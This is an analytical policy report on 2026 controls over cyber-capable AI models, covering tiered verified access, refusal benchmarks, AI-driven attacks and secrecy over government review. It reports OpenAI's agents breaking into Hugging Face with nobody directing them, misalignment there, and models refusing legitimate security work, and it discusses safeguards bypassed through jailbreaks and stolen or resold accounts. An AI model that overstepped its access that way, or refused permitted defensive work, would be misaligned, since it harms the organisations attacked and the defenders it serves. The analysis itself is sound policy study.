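Someone with a question about a worm would therefore apply for Blue. If only the screening systems block the question, approval is enough, as it was with Claude Code. Approval at that level doesn't affect refusals that come from the model's own training, and a test OpenAI published shows how much those can matter. OpenAI gave the models requests from the riskiest end of legitimate security work, such as chaining several exploits together or getting around a login system, and counted how often the models completed them.

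| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary account | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the screening systems raised the completion rate by half a percentage point. Nearly all the remaining requests failed because Sol itself refused them. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked for a program to get past a Mac's protection for stored passwords and read data from the Chrome browser. Sol refused with and without the screening, as did GPT-5.5-Cyber, and only GPT-5.6-Cyber agreed. The share of requests left uncompleted fell from 42.7% with GPT-5.5-Cyber to 5.0% with GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI was responding to researchers who had complained of persistent refusals.

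OpenAI chose test requests that the public model was likely to decline, so a score of 1.5% does not mean that Sol rejects 98.5% of security work. The test leaves out the alerts, patches and logs that most defenders spend their days on. OpenAI admits that its screening can block legitimate defensive work but does not say how often, which is what a hospital or a company like Hugging Face would most want to know.

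A model can also complete a request but do the work badly. On OpenAI's other tests, the specialised model was better than Sol at turning known flaws into exploits in ExploitGym. It was worse at finding flaws and writing them up, apparently because its reports were sometimes too short. It also did worse on the harder ExploitBench under the standard limits. A team that mainly wants to find and fix flaws might lose little by staying with Blue, but specialists could gain a lot from the specialised model. Jared Atkinson of the security company SpecterOps said that GPT-5.6-Cyber had taken less than a day to finish work that earlier models had failed to resolve after weeks of occasional effort.

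The 95% figure means that an honest tester meets few obstacles, but so does anyone who steals that tester's account. At this level, OpenAI relies largely on account controls: identity checks, monitoring, legal promises and, from 1 September, hardware security keys for all individual users in Daybreak. It acknowledged that models with fewer safeguards carry risks from misuse and from misalignment, which had occurred at Hugging Face, and urged customers to keep these models away from sensitive systems and the open internet.

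### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic had meanwhile looked for ways to give defenders the results of a powerful model without giving them direct access to it. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, published on 21 August 2026, Anthropic argued that the greatest risk comes from letting users steer a model directly. A user who can only receive a suggested patch cannot ask for an exploit instead. Anthropic therefore began running Claude Security, its scanning tool for business customers, on Mythos 5. The tool returns a list of findings with severity ratings and proposed fixes, and a person has to approve each patch.

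This is a sensible way round the dual-use problem for any task that someone can define in advance. It suits a worm much less well, because an analyst asks one question, looks at the answer and thinks of another. For that kind of work Anthropic still had to decide whom to trust, and on 6 October it replaced the single level of its verification programme with three. The updated Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes them as follows:

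| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it permits | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, sorting and confirming flaws | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits, building attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and bank transfer networks |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
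| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but longer at present because of demand | None |

The worm question now falls under Defense Access, the easiest level to get. All three levels include Mythos models from version 5.1 onwards. In April, only Anthropic's chosen partners could have expected access to Mythos models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September release describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards, so approval changes what a person may do with a model the public already uses. Extortion, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage and any request with a stated malicious purpose remain forbidden at every level.

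Organisations with more access must meet stricter security requirements. For Defense Access, an organisation must use multi-factor login and replace its API keys, the codes that let programs use the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026 Anthropic will require phishing-resistant login and stop accepting long-lived keys. Red teams must already use phishing-resistant login and company-controlled devices, limit outgoing network traffic and run background checks on staff. The requirements are reasonable for a tool that writes exploits, but they will be hardest to meet for the organisations with the weakest security, which arguably need the most help.

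Anthropic normally requires members to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse. Organisations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models can opt out of retention for internal work, and the company plans to let eligible customers keep the data in cloud storage they control. Until then, most members investigating a break-in would have to give Anthropic the kind of records that Hugging Face was glad to keep in-house.

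Individuals can apply only for Defense Access, and must provide a government identity document and sometimes a live selfie. A freelance bug hunter may use Claude to confirm a flaw but cannot apply for the level that covers writing exploits, however good their record. Small testing firms can apply for Red Team Access if they have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and can show recent work. Membership covers only an organisation's own systems, so a contractor that protects small hospitals needs separate approval for each service it sells, which takes about another week.

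For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews every application in depth "in collaboration with the US government". The company does not say whether officials can veto an applicant. Existing Glasswing members moved to this level without a new review for current models. In June the Commerce Department had drawn up a list of approved Mythos users by order. By October the government was helping to choose the most trusted users as part of Anthropic's normal application process. A firm that tests the French power grid, for example, would have to go through a review involving American officials.

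The October page also lists reasons for turning applicants away, including doubts about identity, laws under which a government might force an organisation to share its access, and work mainly for military, intelligence or police customers. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. The rules are defensible, but applicants in countries with such laws may have no way to satisfy them.

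### Do strict defaults buy time?

The case for strict defaults is strongest for exploits. In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos 5 was far better than Opus 4.8 at building them. Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, but with its classifiers on, it performed about as well as Opus 4.8. Users who could not get past the safeguards were therefore limited to roughly the older model's ability. This protection lasts only until someone else offers Mythos-level ability without safeguards.

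The gain was probably much smaller for finding flaws, as the June dispute over Fable 5 had suggested. Alex Stamos, who supported the security leaders' letter against the government's order, argued that open Chinese models were not far behind Fable 5 at analysing flaws, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). An attacker who needs only that ability can use an open Chinese model and avoid the American defaults.

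Default refusals slow people who depend on a commercial model and cannot or will not prove who they are. These include some criminals, particularly those without the money or skill to run a large model themselves, but also students, volunteer maintainers who have not heard of the programme, and investigators whose employers never applied. A well-funded group can run an open-weight model or take over an approved account, and the spies Anthropic caught in 2025 lied about what they were doing. Identity checks make that lie harder to repeat, though Helton's experience suggests the checks were not demanding at first.

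Hugging Face's change of models is the closest thing to a natural experiment. A skilled team was blocked, downloaded another model and still finished in hours, and an attacker with the same resources could presumably do the same. But the team was using the model to read logs, which takes less ability than building a new exploit against a hardened browser, so GLM 5.2's success with the logs is poor evidence of whether it could build such an exploit.

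The companies' published results mostly count how many requests a classifier stopped or a model completed. They do not measure how long blocked attackers took to find another way, or how many attacks the blocks prevented. Anthropic and OpenAI could learn more by using their records to track how many users applied for approval after a block, how many rephrased the question until it worked, and how many left and never returned.

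## August to December 2026: did the predicted attacks come?

By the last months of 2026, real attacks were a more direct test of the case for urgency than benchmark scores or counts of refusals. British and American officials reported that attackers were using AI much more. But British officials found that the attacks they had seen relied on old weaknesses and cheap models, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI had worried most about new flaws and the strongest models.

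### Which forecasts could fail

A forecast can be proved wrong only if it has a set period and an outcome that other people can count or test. Several of the best-known forecasts lack one or both.

XBOW's *The Chaos Phase*, from 2025, makes a forecast covering 24 months. XBOW sells an AI system that attacks its customers' software to find flaws, so it could win customers if people believed the forecast. Also in 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) forecast how AI would change attacks up to 2027. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, summarises other people's estimates of when China would match the best American models. The NCSC made two more forecasts in November 2026. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports one, and the other is in the headline of the NCSC's own *Cyber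 chief*.

| Author | Date | Period | Prediction | Precise enough to fail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XBOW | 2025 | 24 months | A "chaos phase" with an unprecedented spike in successful intrusions and their impact | Partly. The period is clear, but XBOW gives no number |
| NCSC | 2025 | To 2027 | More attacks, and worse ones, by familiar methods; fully automated advanced attacks unlikely | Yes, apart from the hedge in "unlikely" |
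| Ee and Kraprayoon | June 2026 | About eight months | Open-weight models will trail the frontier by this much if past trends hold | Yes, given an agreed test |
| CSIS | Mid-2026 | Already, or in "slightly less than a year" | China will have models with similar cyber abilities | Barely |
| OpenAI's open letter | August 2026 | "The coming months" | AI-enabled attacks will be far more widespread and sophisticated | No |
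| NCSC | 3 November 2026 | The coming months | A "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents | Barely |
| NCSC | November 2026 | Two years | AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure | Partly. It depends on whether failed attacks count |

XBOW's forecast covers a period that runs into the second half of 2027, so it can't have failed yet. Even then it will be hard to judge, because the company did not say how big a spike would be or which count of intrusions to use. The open letter also leaves out those details and has no end date, so almost any increase would fit its prediction. The estimate that CSIS reported would be wrong only if China still lacked such a model in about mid-2027, and the Chinese government might keep one secret.

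The NCSC's 2025 forecast has held up best. According to ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*, the agency expected AI to make intrusions more frequent and more damaging by improving existing techniques "rather than creating novel threat vectors", and most attackers to use off-the-shelf models. Both predictions closely match what the agency reported in November 2026.

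The NCSC was less accurate about automation. It had thought that skilled people would need to stay involved in advanced attacks. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face with nobody directing them. This showed that a largely automated attack was possible earlier than the agency expected, although no attacker had planned this one. Criminals and spies had apparently not automated their attacks to that degree by December, since people still chose the targets and supervised the attacks that the FBI described.

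### The eight-month lag comes due

Ee and Kraprayoon's figure is the only one in the table that gives a date in 2026. Their eight months, counted from Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April, end on 7 December. In June, Anthropic estimated that rivals would need 6 to 12 months, a range that also starts in December.

To check either figure, researchers would need an open-weight model's results on the tests that Mythos Preview took in the spring, such as ExploitBench or AISI's simulated networks. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was an obvious candidate, but the July estimate of a three-to-five-month lag covered general ability rather than skill at building exploits. Without a direct comparison, the eight-month figure is still an extrapolation from past trends.

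The autumn's attacks don't show how the attackers' models compared with Mythos Preview. The NCSC wrote that attackers were using "cheap, capable open models", but that phrase doesn't identify which ones. Finding a password that someone left exposed takes far less skill than breaking into a hardened browser, so an attacker could do plenty of damage with a model much weaker than the best ones.

The NCSC also found that some attackers were buying access to commercial models from illegal resellers, so they did not have to wait for open-weight models. For these attackers, the lag depends on how well a developer polices its accounts, as it did for the spies Anthropic caught in 2025. Brockman predicted in August that a coming open-weight model would speed up attacks. The timing of the autumn increase fits his prediction, but he never named the model, and attackers had begun misusing a new hacking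 tool before the model was due.

### What officials saw in the autumn

For most of the year, the expected wave of attacks did not appear. On 22 September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, with no comparable rise in attacks. By 3 November, officials had still not seen exploitation rise in step with the number of flaws vendors were finding. Three weeks later, the NCSC announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

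The two November statements probably concern different things, although they look contradictory. At the start of the month, officials were comparing exploitation with the surge in newly discovered flaws. The later warning was about attackers using flaws that were already known. The agency may also have recognised September's increase only after investigating enough incidents. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that security companies that track attackers were also seeing an increase.

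The NCSC attributed the rise to "agentic offensive frameworks". These connect an AI model to ordinary hacking tools, so the model can run a tool, read the result and decide what to try next. Developers originally built them for authorised testing. Officials worried most about ARTEX, a free, open-source framework released in July. Attackers were misusing it by August, according to a summary of FBI alerts in ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026).

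ARTEX disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October, but this did little to stop its spread. A count covering June to late November found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed on the public internet, about 90% of which first appeared after the takedown. Some belonged to researchers and authorised testers, so this isn't a count of attackers. Nobody could recall the tool once other people had copies, as is also true of open-weight models.

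Evidence of attempted attacks is plentiful but vague. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* describes automated attempts to find and exploit weaknesses across organisations' internet-facing systems. The FBI reported campaigns since at least October against several critical infrastructure sectors around the world, including government and law enforcement. Neither agency published a count. Because an AI agent can try to break into thousands of systems for very little money, a large increase in attempts may cause only a small increase in break-ins.

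The best figure for actual breaches comes from Japan. Nippon.com reported in November that the country's privacy regulator had received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, against fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is about 52 a day, up from fewer than 7. The increase is large, but reports can overstate the number of break-ins, because one break-in at a shared supplier can lead many of its customers to file reports.

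Elsewhere, the evidence consists only of individual cases and general statements. Attackers reportedly used ARTEX in an October incident that compromised the European Commission. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the NCSC found some attackers had gained a foothold inside networks, from which an agent or a person could continue the attack. In early December, CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. The fact that CISA responded suggests that each attack went beyond a blocked scan, but the statement doesn't show how many intruders got in.

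Harm is the hardest to establish. The NCSC reported that some attacks had caused downtime. The FBI identified no victims or culprits and announced no arrests, as Skinner (2026) noted in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. Outages had hit Microsoft's platforms, the NSA and the US Department of Agriculture in the weeks before the FBI's warning. Officials attributed most of the disruption to technical faults, although the Agriculture Department did report a security incident.

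### How investigators recognised AI

The agencies were most confident about AI's role when they could identify the software. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) lists common signs of an AI agent: it decides faster, quickly changes a request that has failed, and uses new login details as soon as it finds them. (The FBI writes "super intelligence" for artificial intelligence because of a Trump administration order. It does not mean that the attackers have superhuman AI.) ARTEX can also leave traces that help investigators tell it from other tools.

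None of these signs is conclusive. Attackers have run automated programs for decades, so speed alone proves little, and they can disguise the traces that a tool leaves. Adapting quickly after a failure is better evidence that a model was involved. But even an investigator who knows that an agent was involved doesn't know whether the attack would have failed without it.

The Japanese figures are weaker evidence on this point. Nippon.com reported that many of the breaches were suspected of involving AI, but did not say what share. The timing matches the British and American accounts, and reports of similar trends from three countries in the same months are more convincing than a report from one. There is good evidence that attackers used AI much more that autumn, but no sound estimate of how many breaches they would have achieved without it.

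### Old weaknesses, cheaply found

The NCSC found that the attacks were ordinary. It wrote that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and that a typical attacker could already get everything the agents' hacking tools provided. It judged that good security practice could prevent "nearly everything" it had seen.

The agency's finding deserves more weight than any of the forecasts because it describes incidents the agency had evidence of. The agency had spent months warning organisations about AI, so it had little reason to play down the danger. The finding also fits New Zealand's experience, where intruders were still targeting a flaw catalogued in 2018.

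AI still made the attackers more effective. Compared with people working without such tools, the frameworks were faster and more thorough, adjusted immediately after mistakes, and cost little to run on many targets. In minutes, an agent can find a forgotten key or an unprotected connection between two programs. At a small company, such a flaw might once have gone unnoticed for years, because no skilled intruder would spend a week looking for it. Ee and Kraprayoon had feared this change for hospitals and utilities.

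Restricting Mythos Preview to a few hundred organisations could not have prevented attacks that needed only an open-weight model and an old security mistake. Better account checks might have stopped some attackers who bought resold access to commercial models. But most of the protection available that autumn came from changing exposed passwords, installing updates and taking systems off the internet.

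The restrictions may still have helped. If they kept attackers from finding and exploiting new flaws in large numbers, investigators would see mostly old weaknesses. They would see the same thing if the old flaws worked so well that attackers didn't need new ones. It would be hard to tell from incident reports alone which explanation is right, but attackers preferred old flaws long before anyone restricted a model, which favours the second explanation.

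The NCSC may also have missed the attacks that restrictions are meant to prevent. It found that the current frameworks were noisy and so easy to detect, and warned that future ones might be stealthier. A patient intelligence service using an unknown flaw would be much harder to spot than a criminal running ARTEX. The finding is therefore strong evidence about common attacks but weaker evidence about the most skilled attackers.

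Meanwhile, the strongest models kept improving. On 1 December the NCSC reported that two of them had solved the hardest simulated network AISI had built, in which the designers had planted no flaws, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. The agency called this "a significant step up in cyber capability" and, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, urged all organisations to reassess their risks. The result is a better argument for restricting those two models than the autumn's attacks, because it demonstrates a skill that the attackers in the NCSC's reports had not needed and may not have had.

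Most defenders did not need the strongest models either. In Axios' summer article *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks*, Phil Venables, a former head of security at Google Cloud, described companies that panicked because they could not get Mythos. He said they could run an ordinary public model on their own code and would still be alarmed by how much it found. Morgan Adamski of PwC advised companies to focus on the fundamentals whether or not they had access. The NCSC's findings a few months later supported that advice.

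### How defenders used the time

Software makers fixed large numbers of vulnerabilities during the year. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, had told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave" as AI uncovered years of hidden flaws, The Record reported. The wave had arrived by November, when the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. He said developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had patched more than a thousand in October.

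The Linux project gives a catalogue number to almost any bug fix that might affect security, so its figure includes many bugs that would be of no use to an intruder. But Horne's examples show that well-staffed projects could fix the bugs AI found faster than the volunteers receiving Anthropic's reports could.

Someone else has to install each of the thousand published fixes, and there is much less evidence about that step. The figures available at the end of 2026 mostly described the previous year, when organisations took a median of 43 days to fully repair flaws that attackers were known to be using, according to a Verizon study. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reports that the study also found that exploited flaws were the starting point for 31% of breaches, up from 20% a year earlier. They were therefore already the most common way in, ahead of stolen passwords, before the autumn's attacks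 began.

These figures are a baseline for judging 2026. If organisations sped up, the median of 43 days should fall in the next edition, despite many more patches to install. Otherwise, the share of breaches that start with an exploited flaw will probably rise again. American federal agencies will be tested sooner, because CISA gave them until 7 December to start routinely meeting its three-day deadlines. By then the NCSC was asking British organisations to patch within hours.

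The attacks provide some indirect evidence that the head start had made little difference to at least some defenders by the time they were attacked. If good practice would have prevented nearly everything the NCSC saw, the organisations that suffered those attacks still had basic gaps about five to seven months after Anthropic's April warning. This evidence doesn't cover organisations that closed their gaps and so never appeared in the agency's reports.

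Defenders also had more trouble using AI than attackers did. Dave Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, wrote in September that AI would probably favour attackers in the short term, partly because autonomous defensive systems were not yet mature enough to rely on. An attacker loses little if an agent crashes the victim's server, but a defender's agent that crashes a server causes the kind of outage it was supposed to prevent. Defenders are sensibly cautious as a result, so giving them better models won't speed up repairs by nearly as much as the models improve.

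### The cryptography warning

In the first week of December, the warnings shifted from software flaws to the mathematics behind encryption. Encryption keeps a message secret because reading it without the key would require calculations that nobody can do quickly enough. Experts have long expected quantum computers to break some widely used encryption methods, so the US standards institute NIST has approved replacements based on different mathematics, known as post-quantum cryptography.

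On 2 December the NSA told the owners of America's most sensitive government systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant encryption. It cited recent discoveries by frontier AI companies that affected "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reported that those systems already faced a 1 January deadline under NSA rules. EconoTimes' *NSA Urges National Security Systems to Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) reported that a separate joint statement on the same subject denied an "immediate and widespread threat".

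That night eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the advice in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). They wanted organisations to switch "as soon as possible" but did not explain the urgency. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote more dramatically that he had received a briefing he could not fully share, and told readers to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, two of the most common methods, was in danger. Tsai (2026), who collected these reactions in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, also quoted a report that British officials had confirmed the discovery and saw "no immediate threat".

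Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI gave more details on 5 December. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses were in the mathematics and had always existed. They did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and the companies did not consider them an immediate threat to the public. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) took this as a strong sign that cryptography was not about to collapse.

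The two companies described the remedy much more precisely than the signatories of the August letter had. They named the standards that remained safe and told everyone to adopt them. They also brought their own migration forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing sooner. None of the August signatories had made a commitment like that. The migration takes money and effort, so committing to it is better evidence of sincerity than advising others. Outsiders can check on 30 June 2027 whether the companies met their deadline.

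They were far less precise about the danger. In April, Anthropic had published a technical assessment that named affected programs, described experiments and gave costs. In December, the companies identified no algorithm and did not say how much computing power an attack would need. They also withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. Outside cryptographers therefore could not check how serious the weaknesses were, though the British confirmation meant that readers did not have to rely entirely on the companies. Publishing the withheld details could help attackers, just as publishing an unpatched flaw would.

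The 2027 date is when Anthropic and OpenAI expect to be ready. They didn't estimate when anyone else might find the same weaknesses, noting only that "American labs are not the only research labs". A bank that can't finish until 2028 can't tell from this whether it will be too late. In June, by contrast, Anthropic had given a range of months for rivals to catch up with Mythos Preview.

There is good reason to switch to new cryptography quickly, even without an immediate threat. The NSA warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to read later. A medical record or a diplomatic cable may need to stay secret for decades, and switching next year won't protect a copy that someone intercepted this year. Each month of delay therefore adds to what an attacker could eventually read.

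The fix also existed before the public heard of the danger, which was rarely true of the flaws that Mythos Preview found. Installing it will still be slow. Two rich companies that knew about the weaknesses before almost anyone else gave themselves up to seven months to install it on their own systems.

Anthropic and OpenAI also promised stronger safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. In the same statement, they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. They also said that people come to trust cryptographic systems because they survive repeated attempts to break them. Academic cryptographers make many of those attempts, and the companies did not explain how these researchers would get past the new safeguards.

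## The cost of deciding in haste and the cost of waiting

In December, Anthropic and OpenAI allowed themselves months to change their encryption. Earlier in the year, decisions about who could use the most capable models had often taken days or hours, and the people affected rarely had a say. The main ones compare as follows:

| Decision | Notice | Who was consulted | Evidence or criteria published | Way to appeal | End date or review |
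|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview, April | None, apart from a leaked draft | Anthropic briefed some government agencies | A technical assessment and a safety report, without a false-alarm rate | None outside the company | No end date; a public report promised within 90 days |
| The Commerce Department restricts Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | 90 minutes, according to a source at Anthropic | Amazon and other companies called officials; other departments did not review the letter | None | A licence application or a lawsuit | None announced; lifted after 18 days |
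| The White House asks OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, June | Press reports a day before the launch | OpenAI | None | None announced, though OpenAI could in theory refuse | None announced; ended after 13 days |
| The White House completes its framework for new models, August | 60 days, set by the June executive order | Selected AI companies | None | Unknown | Unknown; each model's review lasts up to 30 days |
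| Anthropic creates three levels of verified access, October | About ten weeks for the strictest login rules | The US government, on applicants for the top level | Entry criteria and reasons for refusal | Anthropic has the final say | Open-ended |

The August framework is the least open of the five decisions, even though officials had 60 days to write it, so lack of time doesn't explain the secrecy. Anthropic acted alone in April, yet it published far more evidence than the government did in June.

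### How a warning changes who decides

Scholars of international relations call this kind of shift securitisation. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the fullest account of it in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Someone with authority, usually a political leader, presents an issue as an existential threat to a state or community. If the relevant audience accepts this, the leader can take emergency measures that would normally need debate and approval. Until then, the leader has made only a "securitising move".

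Immigration is the most common case study of securitization, according to *Securitization and the Construction of Security* (McDonald, 2008). Since 2001, leaders in liberal democracies have increasingly described asylum seekers as a threat to national sovereignty and identity, and have used this to justify military deployments and tighter border controls. Wæver generally regarded treating an issue as a security threat as a failure of normal politics, and preferred to return issues to open debate.

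Louise Marie Hurel applied the theory to AI in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary for RUSI, a London defence think tank. She accepts that frontier models matter to national security, but objects that a small group increasingly decides who may use them, on terms that outsiders cannot see. Foreign users learned in June that they could lose a model overnight, which gives their governments a reason to build their own or rely on open-weight ones. Developers are also easier to pressure when each negotiates alone. A company that the government has just labelled a supply-chain risk, as it had Anthropic, cannot easily refuse a "voluntary" request.

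The theory fits 2026 imperfectly. McDonald criticises it for focusing on speeches by powerful people and neglecting the slower work of bureaucracies. That criticism applies here, because companies gave many of the early warnings, and the government acted mainly through a confidential letter and private messages to developers. The public had little chance to accept or reject the emergency measures because it learned of them afterwards, if at all.

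Securitisation theory also doesn't show that a threat is false. A leader can use the same language about a real danger and an imaginary one, and an audience can believe either. Tests showed that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at building exploits. Saying that officials securitised access to it therefore describes how they made their decisions, and the danger has to be judged on other evidence.

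*When is securitization morally required* argues that emergency treatment becomes a duty when there is a just cause, a right intention, a proportionate response and no less harmful alternative. The June order is hardest to justify on the last condition. Fable 5 already passed some risky requests to a weaker model, so officials could perhaps have asked Anthropic to do this with every security question while it repaired the safeguards. But a jailbreak that got past the classifier might have defeated that measure too, and officials who believed the danger was immediate had some reason to want the model offline.

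### Two kinds of race

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talking about a race to develop AI has its own dangers, separate from those of an actual race. People who believe they are in a race may cut corners on safety and lose patience with careful discussion. Their rivals may hear the same talk and speed up, which can help create an actual race. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted people to describe AI in ways that encourage cooperation.

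The urgency argument often combines a race between attackers and defenders with one between the United States and China. The first is hard to avoid, since defenders such as hospitals can't cooperate with ransomware gangs. The second depends more on what governments choose, and in 2026 people used it to support opposite policies. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models partly because it feared that Chinese military intelligence would use them. An essay in War on the Rocks argued that unpredictable pauses in access push developers and governments towards Chinese models, which are cheaper and nearly as good. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) similarly warned that the restrictions could let China win the competition for foreign sales.

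People can cite the race with China to justify either withholding a model or releasing it, so citing it doesn't help anyone choose. It would be more useful to know whether a restriction keeps an ability from China and how many customers it drives away. The government published no estimate of either in June.

### Private judgement and government secrecy

The earliest criticism was about Anthropic's power. Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, published the week after the April announcement, objected that a private company was making "unilateral decisions" about which infrastructure to defend first. But it also praised Anthropic for taking the danger seriously and supported letting the largest software makers patch first.

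The essay argues that a company choosing partners alone will miss things. Language models do best on software that resembles their training data, such as browsers and popular open-source programs. They probably do worst on medical devices, industrial controllers and the systems of regional banks. An attacker who knows that equipment could supply the knowledge the model lacks, while a defender with the same knowledge might have no access to the model. The essay doesn't test this, but it gives a reason besides fairness to consult specialists, who might have helped Anthropic choose a better list of partners.

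The essay recommended independent audits, compulsory publication of overall performance figures, and paid access for academic and civil-society researchers. It predicted that the problem would eventually lead to regulation, which it said would be hard to get right and need long consultation. The process that followed in the United States was quicker and much less public.

Officials showed the August framework to companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI but did not publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it applies to closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. During the 30-day review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and record who uses it. Companies left out of the meetings had to rely on press reports for these details. Semafor's *White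 House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported that these companies might not volunteer because they knew too little about the framework. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) described critics' fear that the government was quietly deciding who would get a head start.

The secrecy also deprived outsiders of a source of independent test results just as the government gained more influence over releases. The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI, the government's main AI testing unit, to pause its public reports on models while the administration carried out the June order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

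In August, the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. It wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government relied on, and it sued on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government soon sent 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The two sides reached an agreement in September, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration still declined to produce the key documents.

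Its refusal came with a list of what it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the list, which covers 30 records and 60 pages:

- The framework itself is seven pages long and dated 31 July.
- The government identified one record as covering the legal authority for the framework, a draft of an executive order from May.
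- The other 28 records are messages telling AI developers which trusted partners could use a model before its release. They date from 25 June to 17 September.

The government argued that publishing some of the records could cause "grave damage to national security", and that the names of the partners came from developers' confidential customer lists. Both reasons have some force, because a thief could use the names of companies that hold an unreleased model, and developers may share less if they expect it to become public. But the government could publish how long a review takes, which office decides, and how to challenge its decision, since an attacker would learn very little from these, and keep the rest secret.

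### Is it licensing?

In *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis published by Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. Conner's unanswered questions include which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments. He explains the licensing claim in an earlier article for the Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that no single step created a licence, but that the June order against Anthropic showed every developer what could happen to a company that displeased the government. Two weeks after the order, OpenAI accepted limits on GPT-5.6. Altman wrote publicly that the company had planned an open launch and changed it at the government's request.

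Conner accepts that governments should sometimes intervene. He writes that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. He worries about a power with no public rules. A president could, for example, secretly let one political party use a new model before an election and refuse the other. There is no evidence that this has happened, but under the present arrangement outsiders would find it hard to tell.

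Critics who usually disagree with Conner about regulation reached similar conclusions. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) wrote that keeping the framework secret "contravenes the rule of law". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, told Semafor that the approach looked more arbitrary and burdensome than the previous administration's. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* described the June order as part of a pattern of broad executive discretion that bypasses ordinary rulemaking, in which an American agency normally publishes a proposal and invites comments before the rule takes effect.

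The 28 messages support the charge of licensing in one respect, because they show that the government was clearing individual organisations for early access and kept doing so for more than two months after GPT-5.6 became generally available. They don't show that the government was approving public releases, and the White House denied in July that it was doing so.

A formal licence would in some ways be an improvement, because applicants can usually read the conditions, get a decision with reasons, and appeal. Reddy points out in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that with a classified test, a developer has to take part to learn whether its model is covered. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models but called the June version "arbitrary" and "post-hoc".

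### The case against waiting

Those who favour speed argue, with good reason, that delay is also a decision. Attackers don't stop while officials consult, and two weeks of discussion can leave a dangerous model available or defenders without a useful one for that whole time. A government can later restore access to a model it has restricted, but the harm from waiting may be permanent, as when a thief copies and sells a hospital's patient records.

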